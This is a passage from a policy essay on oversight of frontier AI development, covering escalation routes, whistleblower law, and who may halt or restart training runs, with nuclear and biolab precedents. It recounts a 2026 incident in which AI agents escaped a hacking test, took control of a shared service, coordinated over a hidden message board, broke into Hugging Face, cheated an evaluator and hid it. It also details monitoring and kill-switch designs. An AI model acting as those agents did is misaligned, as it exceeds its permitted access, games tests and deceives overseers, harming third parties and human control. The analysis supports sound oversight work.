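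The directors had told the staff almost nothing about why they dismissed Altman, which made it easy to believe they had no reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

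Altman's supporters see the episode as a serious mistake by the board that the staff corrected, while his critics say the only people who could restrain him tried to do so and lost their seats. Either way, the directors' legal authority to dismiss the chief executive was not enough, because they could not keep the company running without him and everyone who wanted him back knew that.

A sealed facility would be vulnerable to the same pressure. Only a few hundred people might know how to operate it, and they would probably be loyal to the manager who had hired them. Her supervisors could reduce this risk by keeping a deputy ready to take over, as US rules allow biology laboratories to do for their Responsible Official. The supervisors should also have powers short of dismissal, because people hesitate to use a power that could destroy the organisation. A director might well vote to delay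 one model by a month, even if they would never vote to remove a successful chief executive.

### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI created this smaller kind of power a month after Altman's return. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the board overrule management's decision about a model. It also set up the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies. The team prepared the evidence for the group's advice.

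Two years later the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical side of the framework, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, after leaving Anthropic. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

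An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both accounts describe senior specialists who each handle one kind of danger, but they differ on whether these people still make up a team. Scandinaro has stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

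OpenAI's explanation for reportedly disbanding its preparedness team was "streamlining", according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. TNW also reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Altman had told staff to concentrate on the main business. Neither fact shows that he wanted weaker safety reviews.

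A reasonable argument for the change is that a specialist who sits with the engineers learns of a problem early and can help fix it, whereas a central safety team's warnings may go unread. TNW also pointed out that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after the reorganisation, so somebody at the company could still hold a model back.

The argument against it is that the monitors have moved closer to the owners. A biologist and a hacking expert in separate groups may each consider a model tolerable when a team that read both their reports would not. The two experts may also come under more pressure from colleagues who want to finish the product. OpenAI's record gives some cause for suspicion, since it had already broken up two other safety teams, one for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people and one for the company's readiness for very advanced AI. In November, California's attorney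 general sued OpenAI and accused it of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is one side's allegation, but the case may bring out internal documents that would help settle the matter.

Much depends on who supervises Jain. TNW reported that OpenAI moved safety back into its research division in July and that her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. If the head of research controls her budget and sees her reports first, the Safety Advisory Group will get its evidence from people whose superior wants the model. The reorganisation may have done little harm, though, if she can take a disagreement straight to Kolter's committee.

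Management could reorganise the Preparedness team without breaking the company's rules, because the 2025 framework gives tasks to the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board but does not require that team to exist. The board's power to reverse a decision is much less useful if the chief executive can reorganise the people who would tell the board that the decision was wrong. A sealed facility could prevent this by requiring the board's consent before the manager disbands, merges or cuts the budget of any team that reviews her work.

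## How does a warning reach someone who can act on it?

Reviewers and auditors examine what other people bring them, but a warning often begins with an engineer who notices something odd during a shift. Escalation means passing that concern to people with more authority, by a set route and within a set time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for responding did not learn of some of the most important signs.

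### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which measured how well the company's models could hack. Staff ran it in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the scores would show the models' full ability. The agents escaped through flaws in a software service that the test environment shared with other internal systems. They were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

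| Date (2026) | Who knew | Whom they told | What they could have ordered | Why the work went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say | Unclear, since OpenAI does not name the team or describe its powers | OpenAI gives no reason |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board | They gave advice on the test, but OpenAI does not say to whom | A halt to the test, directly or through whoever ran it | They advised that stopping was not required |
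| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | JFrog, the company that makes the service's software | A longer suspension of all hacking tests | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nobody | A halt to the test | Nobody at OpenAI had recognised the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face knew of the break-in, and OpenAI learned of it from the public disclosure | Hugging Face told the public; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | OpenAI could have halted the test; Hugging Face could only protect its own systems | OpenAI had not connected the break-in with its agents |
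| 19–20 July | Responders traced a new alert to ExploitGym, then found the link to Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and the public on 21 July | A halt to the test, which they ordered | The test ran for five and a half hours after the alert while staff investigated |

The late-May observation should have been enough to alert someone with the power to stop the work. An agent had reached the internet against the rules, so whatever the explanation, a restriction had failed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reads OpenAI's report as an admission that the company saw models escaping in May and let the evaluation run. The report is less definite about May, and the first explicit decision to continue that it describes came a month later.

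On 27 June the responders worked out which test had caused the alert and that its agents were using the shared service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they then advised against stopping the test. The most likely reason is that hacking looked normal during a hacking test. On-call staff also see alerts that turn out to be harmless, and would be unpopular if they stopped a test each time. But these agents were operating outside the area set aside for the test, which is different from performing well inside it. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, and staff did not discover this until the service broke down in early July.

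The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff took the service offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog. However, OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or see why communication between agents mattered. Other employees had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June.

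Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Repairing the software had not changed what the model had learned to do, and some of these agents, which had been trained during the weeks when the message board existed, soon created a new one.

It is hard to know whether a fuller report would have changed the decision to resume. The responders already knew that agents had seized control of an internal system, which seems reason enough to suspend a hacking test for more than two days. A good escalation route can ensure that the person deciding has the facts, though it cannot guarantee a good decision.

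During the attack, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in before OpenAI made contact, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a worried customer. Three days later, the companies established the connection by comparing stolen credentials that both had found. By then, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

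On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

### A security problem or a problem with the model?

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that examined the incident using both companies' disclosures and an outside investigation. The brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

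The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives two explanations for what happened. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic computer security. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

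These explanations call for different people to receive the warning. A security specialist asks how the agents got out and closes the gap, while a researcher who studies models' behaviour asks whether the model will try again. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. In its timeline, incident responders handled the June and early July alerts. If a behaviour researcher had also received the June alert, they might have predicted that the agents would look for another way out after the repair.

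The panel also points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half of the evidence for several days. Aviation addresses this by collecting incident reports from many operators. The panel describes such systems as an option for AI but does not formally recommend them.

### The parts of an escalation route

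Suppose that during the three-month training run, an engineer sees that the model has contacted an outside computer. She should tell her team leader, who should tell the manager, who should tell the supervisor. If each of the first three passes on a genuine warning 80% of the time, only 0.8³, or 51%, of engineers' genuine warnings reach the supervisor.

A direct line to the supervisor helps a good deal. If the engineer uses it for 70% of genuine warnings, and the two routes fail independently, the supervisor hears of about 85% of them (1 − 0.49 × 0.3). These percentages are only illustrative, and the routes probably don't fail independently, since an engineer who thinks an event is trivial is likely to use neither.

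That is why a sound route starts with a trigger, an observable event that staff must report whether or not they think it is serious. "Any unauthorised connection to an outside network" is a better trigger than "any serious safety concern", because two people looking at the same log would agree on whether a connection had happened, while the second wording leaves the engineer to decide what is serious. Under the connection rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to report the late-May observation. But the facility has to keep the list of triggers short, or recipients will get so many false alarms that they start to ignore the reports.

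The route also needs a named recipient who is on duty and can stop the work. A shared mailbox or chat channel is a bad substitute, because everyone who reads it can assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. The recipient should get the original evidence along with the engineer's own description, because each person who summarises a warning may leave out the part that matters, as apparently happened with the message board.

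A time limit has to match how quickly the danger develops. In July, roughly three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first theft of information from Hugging Face's servers, so a report within a day would have been early enough. But the incident at OpenAI in September was over in less than three hours. For the most serious triggers, the facility should probably require an answer within minutes and a decision within half an hour.

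Every warning needs a default action in case nobody decides in time, and for a dangerous trigger that default should be to pause the work. Otherwise silence has the same effect as approval, and the model keeps running because the recipient is asleep, busy or reluctant to decide. The time limit should apply to the decision, because a recipient can acknowledge an alert in seconds without knowing what to do about it.

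Finally, staff need a way to report a concern without going through the manager. The warning may be about her own decision, or she may hope to solve the problem before her supervisor hears of it. By the government's account, the director at Fort Detrick was slow to report a damaged suit. An AI facility could let any employee contact the manager's supervisor or a named board member without asking her first. She could fairly object if people used this option for ordinary grievances, so the recipient should normally tell her what the concern is, without revealing who raised it.

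### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was fixing how its own warnings reach staff. It was extending a system in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment.

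OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is probably the most valuable change, since it requires someone to show that continuing is safe. In June, the work continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

OpenAI was still building software to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered an alert, and still deciding which behaviour would require escalation. It also promised to make clear who decides whether to pause, notify outsiders or restore a system afterwards. The plan describes how alerts reach the responsible teams, but adds no new route for an employee who thinks those teams have made the wrong decision.

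OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company judged this after it knew what to look for. An earlier page would have helped only if the recipient had acted on it, and the responders on 27 June did receive an alert.

The September incident tested the new arrangements less than four weeks after OpenAI announced them. Staff acknowledged the alert well within the 30-minute goal, but the model ran for about two hours longer than the pause rule should have allowed. OpenAI had described automatic termination for unanswered alerts during evaluations, so it might not have helped in a training run where staff had answered the alert.

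The incident suggests that detection had improved more than decision-making, but one incident cannot establish how often the new system fails. OpenAI paused training again afterwards to add safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) relays a further disclosure from 25 September that agents had sent training and evaluation data out through other companies' services. Those cases happened before the new safeguards, so they don't show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI could provide better evidence by running unannounced drills and publishing how long its staff took to pause the work.

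### Disagreeing with a decision at the nuclear regulator

Alerts suit events that take minutes or hours. An engineer may also believe that the facility has made a wrong decision, such as accepting safety tests that would miss a dangerous ability. Nothing has gone wrong yet and no alert will ever go off, so she needs another way to get people to reconsider.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a process for this for decades. Any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, which is a written objection to an established agency position on a technical or regulatory matter. A panel of three, including one member chosen by the person who objected, examines it and reports to the head of the office concerned, who decides. If the employee still disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the chairman if her office reports to the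 commissioners. The agency keeps a record of the case and can publish it if she agrees, after removing sensitive details.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that important equipment could survive shaking from nearby faults. The head of the office rejected his objection, and the executive director upheld that decision in September 2014. The plant kept operating in the meantime, and the agency published the file.

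Anyone can now read Peck's argument and the reasons his superiors gave for rejecting it. If an earthquake proved him right, nobody could claim that the agency had not known. The process also lets an objector be heard without first persuading her own manager.

This process has two weaknesses that an AI facility should avoid copying. The panel only advises, and the official who decides may be responsible for the disputed position. The process is also slow. It took more than a year in Peck's case, and an AI company might release several models in that time. A facility could keep the panel, the appeal and the record, but set a limit of perhaps two weeks and send the panel's report to the supervisor as well as the manager. For the most serious objections, the disputed step could wait until the panel had reported. Panel members would need clearance, so the facility would have to choose and vet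 a pool in advance.

### What California's SB 53 requires

In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter whose complaints included a lack of whistleblower protection in the AI industry (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). California responded to this concern in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a concern, or have a rule that prevents the report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious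 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard matters because an employer can nearly always find some other rule the employee has broken.

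Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. Warnings can bypass the manager this way, but the process is slow compared with the two weeks between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face.

The definition of a protected employee is narrow. A night-shift engineer may not qualify if her job is to keep the training run going and someone else's is to assess its risks. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected crime or other violation to the authorities. But she is the person most likely to see trouble first, so a sealed facility should give everyone on site, including contractors, the same protection as employees who meet the definition.

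SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office, which must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. These summaries could reveal some of the patterns that the UN panel fears no single organisation will see.

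It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The closest of the others covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did evade controls, and the UN panel found that they had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, but lawyers could dispute whether that raised the risk of catastrophe enough. So a company could have decided in good faith in late June that it had nothing to report.

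OpenAI told the public about the attack a day after recognising its part in it, much sooner than the law would have required. After the disclosures, a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The law could do little about the eight weeks before the disclosures, because the reporting period starts only when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI's staff had not recognised what they were seeing as one.

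### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that worked with Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour.

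OpenAI's first explanation was that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

The employees gave their own account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any intellectual property and called the stated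 reason a pretext.

They also published a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

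OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. In the statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI also agreed with the employees that models need monitoring and promised contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

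As of 10 October, the public had only these two accounts. OpenAI had not published evidence of the breach, possibly for legitimate reasons such as the employees' privacy or the sensitivity of the information. The employees could report what the company had told them, but they could only infer its motives. Both accounts could also be partly true. Someone may break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work that his superiors dislike, and they may then enforce the rule more strictly than they otherwise would.

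SB 53 would probably not protect an unauthorised disclosure to METR, because METR is a private organisation and is not among the recipients the law lists. It could protect warnings to a superior if they concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Korbak would then have to show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. If he did, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

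Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched OpenAI dismiss the person responsible for dealing with METR, apparently without a written explanation, will be more cautious about what she tells an outside assessor. If the three did break a clear rule, the company could reassure her by explaining that rule to its staff in detail.

A sealed facility could reduce the problem by writing down what each employee may tell each outside assessor. Before the manager dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with assessors, someone outside her control should review the evidence and the employee's reply within a few days. The facility could suspend the employee's access during the review, in case there really was a leak. The review would make some justified dismissals slower and more awkward, but it would also give the manager a credible answer if the employee accused her of retaliation.

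### When reporting outside is a crime

Staff at a sealed facility work under stricter confidentiality than those at OpenAI. At a private site, the main obstacles to a warning are contracts and trade secret law. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That excludes warnings about a training run that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 partly fills this gap by also protecting reports of a grave danger.

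At a government site the information may be classified, and an employee who gives it to an unauthorised person can go to prison. California cannot change that, because state law does not override federal secrecy rules. An engineer on a classified project may therefore break the law by reporting to California's attorney general, even if an engineer doing the same work at a company could do so legally.

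American intelligence agencies have a lawful route for urgent complaints that involve secret information. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor takes the complaint to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government who has clearance to read it. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions for doing so securely.

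In 2019 this route nearly failed. An inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it within seven days because government lawyers had advised that the law did not require him to. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them, and they received it about three weeks after the deadline. The route specified which complaints to forward, to whom and by when, but nothing happened automatically when an official withheld one.

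A sealed AI project outside the intelligence agencies might not come under that law, so its creators would have to provide an equivalent. They should name at least two people outside the manager's chain of command, get them security clearances before work begins, and let any employee contact them from inside the site over a line the manager does not control. If one of them does not act on a complaint in time, the complaint should go automatically to the other. Employees would then not have to choose between staying silent and breaking the law.

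## Who can stop the work, and who can restart it?

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the work. The facility also needs a restart rule that sets the condition for resuming work and names who must agree to it. Without one, a manager could obey an order to halt and restart the work an hour later.

Several people can hold stop authority over the same training run.

| Who | What they can halt | How fast | Who can overrule them |
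|---|---|---|---|
| Any technical worker | The run or test they are working on | Minutes | Senior staff, after a first short halt |
| Manager | Any work on the site | Minutes | The supervisor or the board |
| Board | Any project, and any step that needs its approval | Hours to weeks, depending on how soon it can meet | The owners of a company, by replacing directors; at a public body, the legislature |
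| Regulator | Whatever its law or licence covers | Days to months | The courts |
| Head of government | Everything at a government site, but at a private one only what the law allows | As long as it takes to reach someone inside | The legislature or the courts |

The worker who notices a problem has the least power to keep a run stopped, while the regulator can keep it stopped for years but may be the last to hear of the problem. A facility therefore needs several parties with the authority to stop work, and rules for handing control of a halt from one to the next.

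### A design for a government project

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a single US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a training run halted at once. The worker would tell a designated contact, who would stop the run without needing anyone else's agreement. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

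This first halt would be short. Extending it would take the approval of increasingly senior people, and the expert board would have the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this board to be stronger than the one that oversees US nuclear weapons plants, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. Her board's decisions would bind the project, but only on technical safety. The board could halt a model's development but could not negotiate with a rival country about what happens next.

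The board would also vote when nobody had raised an alarm. The project would have to stop at fixed checkpoints: before a training run, after its long first phase, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets any more access to systems, data or computing power. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, and the work could continue only if a supermajority approved. Restarting a run after a pause would require the same.

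Requiring a supermajority makes the board much less likely to approve a dangerous restart. Suppose the board has five members, each of whom independently misjudges 10% of safety cases. If three votes are enough, the board approves about one dangerous restart in 117. If it needs four, it approves about one in 2,200, but it also refuses about 8% of safe restarts instead of just under 1%. The benefit would be smaller if members tended to make the same mistakes.

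Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's. She would still require one from the project, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The project could finish one model, fail to make a safety case for the next and stand idle for years. A board would find that very hard to accept if the government had created the project to beat China.

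### One alarm, hour by hour

Suppose that at 2 a.m. in the seventh week of the three-month training run, an engineer sees the model trying to reach a computer outside its zone. She calls the point of contact, who halts the run at 2.05. By 3 a.m., the deadline Hastings-Woodhouse gives as an example, she has sent a report justifying the halt to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams.

If the teams find an innocent explanation, such as a program that checks the time against an outside clock, a senior colleague could restart the run early that morning. If the threat looks credible, the teams tell the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch within several more hours, perhaps by 8 a.m.

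The board extends the halt that morning. The research team now has to explain what the model was doing, why that could not happen again, and how staff would respond if it did. Writing this safety case might take three weeks, and the run resumes only if four of the five board members accept it.

This plan is weakest at night, when everyone senior may be asleep. A longer halt needs their approval, so without it the run might restart by default. Instead, the run should stay halted until someone with the authority to restart it signs, even though some needless halts would then last until morning. Two points of contact should also be on duty, neither with the right to refuse a halt, because an engineer who couldn't reach a single contact would be unable to stop the run.

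### Sabotage and the missing off-switch

If anyone can stop a run, a saboteur can too. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which workers can only request a halt and the compliance or risk team quickly decides. Experts disagree about how fast a model could get out of control, so it is unclear whether that would be quick enough. She considers it most cautious to let any staff member stop a run immediately, and expects that requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit sabotage.

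She is probably right, because short halts cause little delay. A three-month run lasts about 2,160 hours. A saboteur who caused a needless one-hour halt every day would delay the project by 90 hours, or about 4% of the run, plus the time needed to restart. The saboteur's colleagues would also become suspicious within a week. An insider who wanted to do lasting damage could do it more quietly by corrupting the training data.

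For decades, Toyota has let anyone on its production lines pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but that right does not let them stop anyone else's work. Toyota's workers see faults often enough to get used to pulling the cord, whereas an engineer at an AI facility might need to stop a run once in her career. She would need regular drills and some evidence that the last person to stop a run had not suffered for it.

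The President might want to halt a run because a rival country has threatened to attack the site. Since the site has no outside network connection, the order has to go through the point of contact. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast message does not help if the person who receives it obeys the manager instead, so at least one of the people who can carry out the order should work for the supervisor.

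The site could also have a separate circuit that can only cut the power. It would have to cut off the site's backup generators too. The circuit would carry no data out, so it would not help anyone steal the weights. However, an enemy who got control of it could stop the work at will.

OpenAI, whose research systems are not fully sealed from its staff, has built a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once someone stops the job, Control Room no longer grants permission. The job can take up to 35 seconds to stop because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all the frontier models' requests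 until it works again, which is the right default.

A second AI model watches each frontier model in training and can tell Control Room to stop it. The company also stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This should help prevent delays like the one in September. But the 35-second limit for stopping a job starts only when a person orders the stop or the monitor triggers it, and stopping jobs faster does not settle who may restart them.

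### Two decisions by the nuclear regulator

On 24 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down its only running reactor within 36 hours, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC's executive director, Stello, told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that investigators had confirmed the tip before the agency issued the order. The investigators found that control room staff had been sleeping on shift from time to time for at least five months. Managers either knew and tolerated it or should have known.

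The regulator had missed an earlier chance to act. In June 1985, according to NRC records, one of its inspectors saw an operator at the reactor's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep.

The order also required the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to produce a detailed plan for meeting every NRC requirement before it could ask to restart. The company admitted that its efforts since 1984 had not corrected the root causes of the operators' behaviour. The NRC's chairman told the company's executives that September that the plant would not reopen soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). In April 1989, two years after the order, the commissioners voted to allow a restart. One of them abstained because he had once served on the company's board. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants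 a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

The same agency hesitated to shut down a plant in 2001. After operators at another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, the NRC asked operators of similar plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the tubes required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order but shelved it, and the two sides compromised on a shutdown in mid-February.

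On 7 March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid from leaking tubes had eaten through the steel, probably over several years, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

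*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down and had instead used its guidance on licence changes. The NRC underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. It took more than a year to give a rationale for its decision, and it disagreed with the GAO's recommendation that it write guidance for shutdown decisions.

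The NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that report, according to the trade magazine ENR. The auditors' findings suggest that the delay was a poor decision whatever the staff's motives. The plant restarted in March 2004, after two years of repairs and closer supervision.

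The two cases involved different kinds of evidence. Anyone can recognise a sleeping operator, and sleeping on duty breaks a plain rule. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to act on a probability, and the inspection that would settle the matter could only be done during the shutdown that the owner wanted to postpone. Even with clear evidence, a regulator may not act firmly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 order with the NRC's lenient treatment of another sleeping case in 2007, and finds no apparent reason for the difference.

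Most decisions at an AI facility will resemble the one at Davis-Besse. The manager will say the model is probably safe, the decisive test will require a pause, and each day of the pause will cost a lot of money. A supervisor should therefore write down in advance which missing tests justify a halt, and require the manager to show that delaying the test is safe.

### The halt at Fort Detrick in 2019

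On 15 July 2019, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick to stop research on pathogens on the government's list of select agents. A storm had ruined the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's waste water, and the laboratory had switched to a chemical system. Inspectors found that the new equipment leaked and researchers were not following the rules properly, according to The Independent. Officials told the Army Times (2019) that there were no associated health risks.

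The CDC could enforce its order by suspending the federal registration that the laboratory needs to handle these pathogens. Other research continued, and the laboratory was later able to begin work on the new coronavirus because that virus was not on the list of pathogens that require registration.

The restart came in stages, according to the U.S. Army (2020). In November 2019 the CDC lifted part of the suspension, but Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. The CDC restored the full registration on 27 March 2020, after visiting the site. An AI facility could likewise let a halted team first run small experiments, each with its own approval, and resume the large training run only after an inspection.

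The halt had not been very visible from outside. Maryland's members of Congress complained in a letter that the Army had not formally told them about the order (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, *Van Hollen, Cardin, Trone Press Army for Answers on Shutdown*, 2019).

In 2009 the laboratory's commander, Colonel John Skvorak, suspended its research on select agents when officials found problems with its inventory records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. So a manager can stop her own programme. But Skvorak was already under intense scrutiny, because the FBI had recently named one of the laboratory's scientists as its main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks.

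### The AI pauses of 2026

No regulator is known to have ordered any of the main AI pauses of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and when to continue.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What permitted a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met new security requirements | OpenAI's own decision, while it was strengthening its safeguards |
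| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Apparently, customers' use of released models | OpenAI's own decision, after new safeguards and tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Apparently, access to the earlier GPT-6 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards, with no public date |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests by outside evaluators, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Apparently, its other training | Anthropic's own decision |
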